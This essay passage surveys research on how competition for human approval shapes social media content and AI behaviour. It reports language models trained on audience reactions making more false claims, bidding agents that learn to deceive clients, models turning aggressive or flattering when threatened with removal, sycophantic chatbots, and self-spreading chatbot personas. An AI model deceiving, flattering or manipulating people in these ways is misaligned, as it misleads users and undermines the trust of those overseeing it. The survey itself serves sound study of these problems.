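Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional word of this kind in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, while words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference. On gun control and climate change, the effect was stronger among people who shared the tweeter's politics than among opponents.

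Positive words sometimes spread more than negative ones. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tried the method on six other collections of tweets and found that moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two. In one of those, about COVID-19, the effect disappeared when they controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. In five of the six collections, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. It is implausible that these letters cause sharing, so correlations in data like these are weak evidence about causes.

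*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the original study with 849,266 messages and found a 15% increase in shares per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an increase of 12%, which would mean 57% more shares for a message with four such words than for one with none. The pattern now looks real, but it is still a correlation, so a message full of moral outrage may spread because of the event it reports rather than its wording.

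### What people click on and what they say they want

People might share angry posts because they want to read them. To test this, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed), then asked the person about all of them in random order. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

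| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook also found that users were more likely to call its most widely seen posts "bad for the world" than its average post. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

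Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers chose from only about twenty tweets per person, which may have included few civil ones from the other side.

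Saying yes or no to a tweet is also shallow reflection. Someone who enjoys seeing opponents mocked might stop enjoying it after getting to know a few of them, and a survey about tweets cannot detect such a change.

### Using a platform and wishing it gone

A person can use a platform every day and still be worse off because it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would carry out some of the choices. The researchers averaged the answers among users of each platform.

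| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers offer other students money to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row compares having TikTok with being left out while everyone else has it. The last row compares having TikTok with a campus where nobody does. If we count life on a campus without TikTok as zero, the average user is at −$24. They stay because leaving alone would cost them another $55, putting them at −$79. The average student would have paid for a campus without TikTok, but an economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok made these students better off.

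The students were divided, with 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users willing to pay for everyone to leave. Like the households that burned their grain, these students would each lose by stopping alone, but their loss would come from missing out rather than from punishment by others. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. A company can therefore attract users by making life worse for people without an account, as well as by improving its product.

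The students put a high value on everyone keeping navigation apps, so they did not simply dislike technology. But only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The experiment also can't show how much of the problem comes from engagement ranking, because students put a price on the whole platform.

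### Showing people less hostility

If ranking rules select which posts spread, changing those rules might also change what people think. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

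People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or shares, so the platform might have lost little by showing less hostility.

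In this study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement would then promote political posts in general, including hostile ones, which made up a third of the political posts in these feeds. But Milli and colleagues found that even among political tweets, those in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. Both studies could be right, because they measured different things a year and a half apart and X often changes its ranking formula.

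### Approval from both sides

Some researchers want platforms to use bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that people on opposing sides like. Suppose 1,000 people on the left and 1,000 on the right see two posts. The first pleases 900 on the left and 100 on the right, and the second pleases 450 on each side. If the platform ranks posts by the total number of people pleased, the first post ranks higher, by 1,000 to 900. If it multiplies the two sides' approval rates instead, the second post ranks higher, by about 0.20 to 0.09.

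Twitter adopted a related rule for Community Notes, the corrections that users add to misleading posts. The rule favours notes that win support from people who otherwise disagree, and Twitter's researchers found that these notes were more helpful and better at correcting false beliefs. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

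*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a much larger field test. In the test, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One group saw political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Four other groups' feeds followed different rules, and a control group kept its normal feeds.

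Across all five rules, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The rule based on approval from both sides had no statistically significant effect on polarization by itself. The clearest effects came from adding news from credible outlets, and from promoting constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage. The new feeds did not detectably change people's well-being, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X.

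These effects may be smaller than a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones. But the pooled result for polarization was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could explain some of it.

Agreement between two sides also doesn't guarantee that a value is good. Many Catholics and Protestants in 1600 agreed that courts should burn witches, so a post demanding more trials could have scored well under a bridging rule. Early attacks on the slave trade would have scored badly if planters had been one of the two sides.

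### From seeing a message to holding a value

A post can reach millions of people without persuading anyone, since people share posts to mock them and much sharing is among people who already agree. The best evidence that ranking can change political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

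Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. They also gave higher priority to issues such as crime and immigration, which is closer to a change in values, since people often change their values by ranking them differently. But their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party stayed the same.

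Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people start following accounts that the ranked feed shows them, especially conservative activists, and keep following them after turning ranking off. This could also explain why a large 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones. However, people who had already chosen a chronological feed may respond differently from those who had not. The conservative shift may reflect the preferences of X's owner as well as what users engage with.

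Feeds can also make a value look far more common than it is. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who worked on the studies of moral language, says that a small percentage of users produce a disproportionate share of hostile posts. Suppose that 20 people in a community of 1,000 each post ten insults a day, while the other 980 each post something friendly once a week. Then 59% of the posts are insults, although 98% of the members never write one. Most members have better values than the posts suggest, but a newcomer who copies the majority of posts will learn to insult people.

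Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people can't measure this kind of imitation, because politicians, journalists and other users still get the same rewards for what they post. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking rule for all users, because posters would then adapt. To test this, a platform could change the rule for everyone in some regions but not in others, and compare what people in the two groups post and say they value over several years.

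## What is selected when AI systems compete for human approval?

People who post for an audience have to notice what it rewards and imitate that. A company can train an AI system directly on people's reactions, using millions of conversations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text. If a model picks up a bad habit because people reward it, the habit reaches everyone who uses the model.

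### How approval changes an AI system

Developers usually train a model on enormous amounts of text, then on examples of good answers. Many then add preference training, in which people, or AI models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question. The training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Even a weak preference among raters can add up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of the cases where it should correct them, and raters prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. If each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 55/45, the model will flatter users in 65% of those cases after ten rounds.

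Users also choose between finished products. If they leave a blunt chatbot for a charming one, charm becomes more common without any model changing. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and developers advertise their rankings. Companies also test new versions on some users before releasing them to everyone.

Finally, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) can revise its own strategy. After losing a contract, it can review what happened, write itself new instructions and bid again. No developer has to choose the new strategy or even know about it.

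When AI systems compete for human approval, honesty and users' welfare affect what is selected only if they change how people react, so a false claim that nobody checks gets as much approval as a true one.

### Training on an audience's reactions

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen and Llama (about 8 billion parameters each), wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing versions for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

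The trained models then competed against their original versions on new material, while the AI model GPT-4o checked for false or harmful content. The table shows the second method's results. A gain of 7.51 points means the audience chose the trained model's version 57.51% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points above 50%) | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
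|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,000 to 48. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can win over an audience without making more false claims. Some of the increases were very small. Only about four more in 1,000 of Qwen's sales pitches were misleading, and the pitches barely gained appeal.

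The paper's abstract mismatches some of these numbers. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches, and the second from Llama trained on the comments as well. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, and many of the falsehoods were small. One pitch called a watch case silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Such errors would be hard for readers to notice, and they made the text more specific or dramatic.

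Campaign statements also became more populist. The untrained model called one candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained model said the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou count this as harm because such language oversimplifies politics and divides people. That is a political judgement, and a candidate who believes the second statement might consider it more honest.

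The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. Populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer.

Real people responded much like the simulated ones in the one task where El and Zou tested this. Participants chose between sales texts by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and preferred the trained version's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they only read the descriptions. A customer who pays for a silicone case and receives a hard plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and training on those reactions might have favoured accuracy.

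El and Zou measured changes in messages but did not test whether a model that had learned to exaggerate about watch cases also became less honest in other situations. That is possible, because Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely.

### Agents that learn from losing

Agents can pick up deceptive habits without any further training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed in 50 invented bidding contests, each with one client and two bidders. The bidders knew their own true abilities, costs and timelines, but the client saw only what they said. GPT-4o played the client and also compared the bids with the truth. Six leading models from 2025 each had one chance to review a contest and rewrite their instructions.

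When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, GPT-5 won 6% of contests before revising its strategy and 48% afterwards. It deceived in 64% of its turns before the revision and 78% afterwards. The other five models also won more and deceived in more of their turns.

It is much less clear that deception caused the extra wins. The agents were deceptive from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their contests, depending on the model. GPT-5's false claims rose only from 3.5 to 3.9 per contest, while wins increased eightfold. The model may have learned to lie more skilfully, or to pay more attention to what the client wanted.

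Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that once deception is common, a rare alternative could not displace it. To show this, they would have to introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and follow them over many rounds, but in their study each agent revised its strategy only once.

Some agents were told to favour truthful strategies when they revised, and they could still win. Gemini won every contest under this instruction and deceived in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it revised freely. However, Gemini and another model, Kimi, made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per contest under the instruction, while agents that revised freely made about 3.7. They made more false claims in fewer deceptive turns, so their wins don't show that honest bidders can win.

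Strategies aimed at honesty also transferred less well. When agents reused a strategy from one contest in nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies aimed at deception. Qwen won only two thirds with a strategy aimed at honesty, although this was still far more than the 11% to 22% that agents won without revising.

The clients never found out whether the winner could do the job, so bidders could lie without risking later business. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. If clients could see how earlier projects had turned out, an agent that promised too much might soon stop winning contracts.

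### Judges change how models compete

Models can also become more aggressive just from being told that they are in a contest. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put four leading models into a discussion and told them that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". The researchers then scored each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery.

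For essays on social topics, the average score for these behaviours rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under threat of removal. Factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions with a definite answer, the behaviour score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. The models could compete more on style when a question had no definite answer.

A fair judge, which commented on qualities such as correctness and clarity after each round, reduced the behaviour score for essays to 0.71 and raised accuracy to 0.36. But on difficult factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the comments discouraged the guesses needed to search for answers.

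Ma and colleagues also tried a biased judge, which praised its favourites regardless of what they wrote. Several models responded with much more flattery but attacked one another less. An AI system that depends on a vain or biased customer may face similar incentives.

This experiment did not train the models or let them rewrite their instructions, so it shows how existing models respond to a threat. When Ma and colleagues told the same models after the contest that they had lost, all four praised their rivals in more than 90% of cases. Praising a rival at that point required no sacrifice, and neither does professing other values. Still, the models' aggression seems to have depended heavily on the situation, so it is weak evidence of a lasting value.

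### Flattery that people prefer

**Sycophancy** is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, and the update made the model excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

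OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

Flattery also occurs in models that nobody has withdrawn. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to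 clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In an experiment described in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a flattering version became about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

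However, the other version was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred flattery to condemnation, which doesn't show that they would prefer it to a fair answer. The condemning chatbot might also have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. In another experiment, 804 people read about conflicts in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong. Those who saw a flattering answer were again less willing to make amends, which is better evidence that flattery can harm people's judgement.

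Sycophancy varies a lot between models. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user. A Llama model did so in 47% to 73% of cases, depending on the language and the test, while a GPT model averaged 21% to 23%. But rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that rephrasing a user's assertion as a question can change the result substantially.

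### Do human preferences cause the flattery?

Sycophancy often starts before preference training, the stage usually blamed for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through every stage of training and gave them three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, each model's score on every test was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and reduced it in some of the others.

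This is good evidence that developers can't cure sycophancy by changing preference training alone. Human approval could still be a cause, though. Developers often take their example answers from other AI models that have already had preference training, so one model can learn flattery from another. The three models also didn't learn from ratings by a commercial chatbot's users, the kind of ratings OpenAI blamed for its failed update.

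It also matters whom developers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much the winning and losing answers agreed with the user in three large collections of human judgements. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the winner was the more agreeable answer.

| Source of the judgements | All claims | Mistaken claims about morality or relationships |
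|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Paid workers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| People in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some of this agreement was appropriate, since users are often right. The 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena is the most worrying figure, because voters there rewarded agreement most strongly when the user needed correcting. People in the five-country study slightly preferred answers that agreed less with claims that needed correcting. A developer who trained on the study participants' judgements would get different results from one who tried to climb the Chatbot Arena rankings.

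Chatbots that remember their users may add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A profile could help a model explain a mistake in terms the user understands, but it also gives the model clues about what the user wants to hear.

### Do companies pay for flattery?

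OpenAI's quick retreat suggests that a company can suffer when people catch its model flattering them. The flattery was so crude that users mocked it publicly, and OpenAI had to admit a mistake and promise better tests. Yang and colleagues also mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases in which chatbots allegedly reinforced delusions or contributed to deaths.

The penalty for flattery has limits, though. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 and about 800 million by October. OpenAI had faced a backlash for making a model too flattering, but when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, many people protested because they missed the older model's warmth, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

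Subtle flattery is also hard to notice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were about as likely to call the flattering chatbot objective or fair as the one that criticised them. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that users might lose trust in a chatbot if they could see that it was flattering them. An experiment could show some users how often a chatbot had agreed with people on both sides of the same argument, and count how many switch to another chatbot.

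### Personas that users copy

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that spread with their users' help. Most of them started in GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. In a long conversation, a chatbot would take on a mystical character, often with a name and a fascination with spirals, and tell the user that it had awakened. The user then posted its messages online, sometimes with "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

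A seed prompt spreads rather like a chain letter. One that produces a moving conversation and asks the reader to pass it on will reach more people than one that does neither. This doesn't require the chatbot to want anything. Small changes can also accumulate, because users edit the prompts and their chatbots write new ones. The posts may later end up in other models' training data.

These personas come closer to spreading a lasting value than a sales pitch does. Some users came to believe that their chatbot was conscious and that they had a duty to defend it, and they spent weeks or months on the cause. This harmed some users but not all. Lopez describes people who seem to have lost touch with reality, but others enjoyed the company or joined a community.

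Lopez's evidence comes mainly from posts on Reddit and similar sites, so it can't show how common the personas are. People who tried a seed and found it silly had little reason to write about it, and some of the posts may have been role-play. To test whether the personas spread by copying, researchers could give different seeds to similar groups of volunteers and count how many passed each one on. They would also need to check how the volunteers were doing months later.

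### Persuading people with or without the truth

AI systems can flatter people by agreeing with them, but they are also good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. All of them tried to change British people's views on political issues in text conversations.

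The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters shifted them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. After coaching in which they could practise against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7 points. In a separate test, people who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked to a professional canvasser.

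The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

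An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when a developer selects directly for persuasion. It included 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. In one experiment, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. For the open models in the study, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

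Other ways of increasing persuasion came with larger drops in accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but did not persuade more people. The models probably said false things because they made so many claims. A developer might therefore be able to remove the errors and keep most of the persuasive power, but only by checking the claims, because a developer can't tell from the audience's reactions which ones are false.

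These studies measured opinions on particular policies, and most of the change faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

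One conversation is therefore unlikely to permanently change what someone cares about. Talking to the same chatbot every day for years might have a different effect, which single-conversation experiments can't test. The participants were also paid, and outside a study many people would stop long before they had read 37 claims about British policy.

### When truth helps a model win

Competition between AI systems can also favour the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two AI models a story and a question about it. One model argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could quote from the story. The judge had not read the story but could see which quotations were genuine.

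Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. That side could usually find better evidence in the story.

In later tests, this advantage depended on the task. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial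 Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI system.

In the persuasion studies, by contrast, nobody argued back. A chatbot could make 37 claims in a row, and the listener had to check them alone. A second chatbot arguing the other side would have had an incentive to point out the first one's errors, although it might have added some of its own.

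An opponent also needs evidence to expose a falsehood. In one version of the bidding contests, the agents could question each other over several rounds before the client decided. When the researchers did not say whether deception was allowed, 80% to 92% of these contests still contained falsehoods. A bidder could accuse its rival of inventing experience, but only the rival knew its own record. Khan and colleagues' debaters had both read the same story, so each could catch the other misusing it.

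This makes debate more useful for facts than for values. Two models arguing about whether loyalty matters more than fairness have no story to quote from, and no one can prove that a judge who prefers the more moving speech is wrong. The models can still correct each other about what happened in places where people put loyalty first.

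## Can good values hold their own in the long run?

If nobody can prove which side of an argument about values is right, good values might lose over the centuries even with capable defenders. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated this for more than twenty years with little direct evidence, so the answer depends largely on which assumptions about the future are plausible.

### The pessimistic case

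In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the idea that evolution keeps producing more worthwhile forms of life. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and can become more efficient by handing over parts of their thinking to specialised software. In the end there may be no conscious beings left, although the economy keeps growing and technology keeps advancing. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but only work, because anyone who spends time on music, jokes or friends falls behind. Bostrom argues that the only remedy may be a worldwide policy that changes which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing some and subsidising others.

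Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects everyday cases of the same process. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others then switch off their filters too, until nobody earns anything.

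Alexander thinks people have avoided the worst effects of competition because they have had resources to spare, their bodies need food and rest, and they sometimes agree on rules. He expects technology to weaken the first two protections, for example by creating machines that can compete without rest.

### Races nobody wants, and rivals who want to race

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is a race that harms everyone in it, like the fish farmers' race. The farmers would all sign an enforceable contract to run the filters, since earning $700 is better than earning nothing. Arms races are often similar. Such agreements are hard to reach, but everyone involved has a reason to want one, and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

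The problem is harder when a competitor's values themselves give it an advantage. Carlsmith imagines agents, which he calls "locusts", that want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They would gain nothing from a treaty to slow down. A fish farmer who liked filthy lakes would likewise gain nothing from an agreement to keep the water clean, so the other farmers would have to stop him.

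Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. This frightens him, because an authority strong enough to do it could also stop people from experimenting, or fall into the hands of a tyrant, and its subjects might have no rival society to escape to.

He adds that a world of locusts might not be completely worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. But nothing in their situation would make them kind to the weak.

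### Copying a rival's strategy

The main argument for optimism is named after strategy stealing, an idea from game theory. In some board games, such as Hex, an extra move never hurts. The second player therefore cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so are at no disadvantage. If people whose AI systems serve them faithfully control 99% of the world's resources, and hostile AI systems control 1%, the people can invest, build and defend themselves in whatever ways the hostile systems do, and should keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

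Good values can plausibly hold their own in the long run because agents with very different goals need many of the same things before they can pursue them. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* describes two phases, one for gaining influence and one for using it to fulfil one's values. For example, a charity and a casino owner who put their savings in the same fund get the same return, and they behave differently only when they spend the money.

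If the assumption holds, those with good values can expect to keep only the share of the world's resources they start with. If they start with 1% and copy their rivals perfectly, they will end up with about 1%.

Carlsmith lists several ways in which it could fail. The examples in this table are invented.

| Source of the rival's advantage | Example |
|---|---|
| It is willing to use everything up | A rival burns down each forest to reach the next one sooner. Agents who want forests cannot do the same. |
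| It has no moral rules | A rival wins a contract by lying about its experience. |
| Its methods are themselves bad | A rival runs its mines with forced labour, which is the kind of suffering the others want to prevent. |
| It has nothing fragile to protect | A rival made entirely of machines can poison the air that its human opponents breathe. |
| It does not care what its successors value | A rival gives power to any fast-growing successor without checking its goals. |
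| It does not stop to think | A rival launches a plan that it would reject by its own standards if it considered the plan for a week. |
| Its values are easier to sell | A rival's message appeals to people more, whoever delivers it. |

Some of these advantages may disappear in practice. The liar loses business once clients compare their experiences, and forced labourers run away or work badly. Liberal societies have done well against dictatorships over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks a century is a short record for judging every possible political system.

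He also concedes that picking the rival from all imaginable value systems is slightly unfair, since one of them will always be better suited to any given contest. Good values only have to beat the rivals that somebody creates or that arise by accident, and nobody knows how many of those will resemble locusts.

People can also lose through their own mistakes, even if no rival outfights or outspends them. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano worried that some people would hand their resources to an AI system with goals different from their own because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

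### When some values are easier to sell

A **persuasion asymmetry** is a difference in how easily people can be talked into one value rather than another. It is especially awkward for the strategy-stealing assumption. A movement that preaches forgiveness can match the budget, chatbots and timing of one that preaches revenge. But if revenge is the more exciting message, the forgiveness movement can match its appeal only by preaching revenge too, which means giving up forgiveness even if the movement keeps its name.

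A small difference in how persuasive two values are can have a large effect on how many people hold each. Imagine that half of a population favours forgiveness and half favours revenge. Each year 2% of the forgivers are talked into revenge, and 1% of the avengers are talked into forgiveness. The share who favour revenge rises towards two thirds and levels off there, because 1% of the larger group is then as many people as 2% of the smaller one.

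The outcome is worse if people change their minds only when they meet someone from the other camp, because a camp that is losing members then also has fewer people to argue for it. If the same percentages apply to people surrounded by opponents, and fall in proportion as opponents become rarer, revenge reaches 73% after a century and 99% after about 460 years.

No one has to seize power for this to happen. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* points out that there are many ways to spread values a little, since people and institutions keep changing their tastes anyway. Protecting the forgivers' property would not help much, because if they change their minds, their property will serve their new values.

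In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI to make persuasion easier through feeds that select what people read, chatbots trained to promote an ideology, and software that coaches a speaker during a conversation. He thought defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse. He worried more that people would use these tools on themselves to strengthen the beliefs they already hold. Nearly everyone is wrong about something, so nearly everyone who did this would make some of their own mistakes harder to correct.

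AI systems have since become more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in single conversations whose effects mostly fade.

### The exchange over attractive values

A commenter on the essay replied that "attractive values" would have an advantage with or without chatbots, so the problem was not really about AI.

The commenter gave some reasons not to panic. The values people find most attractive after a new technology arrives will probably resemble those they found most attractive before it, which are already common. Someone probably couldn't persuade humanity to fill the universe with paperclips (a standard example of a pointless goal), because people promoting more appealing values would easily win the argument. The usual hope, according to the comment, is that when people deliberate, they come to find more thoughtful versions of their current values more attractive than random bad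 ones.

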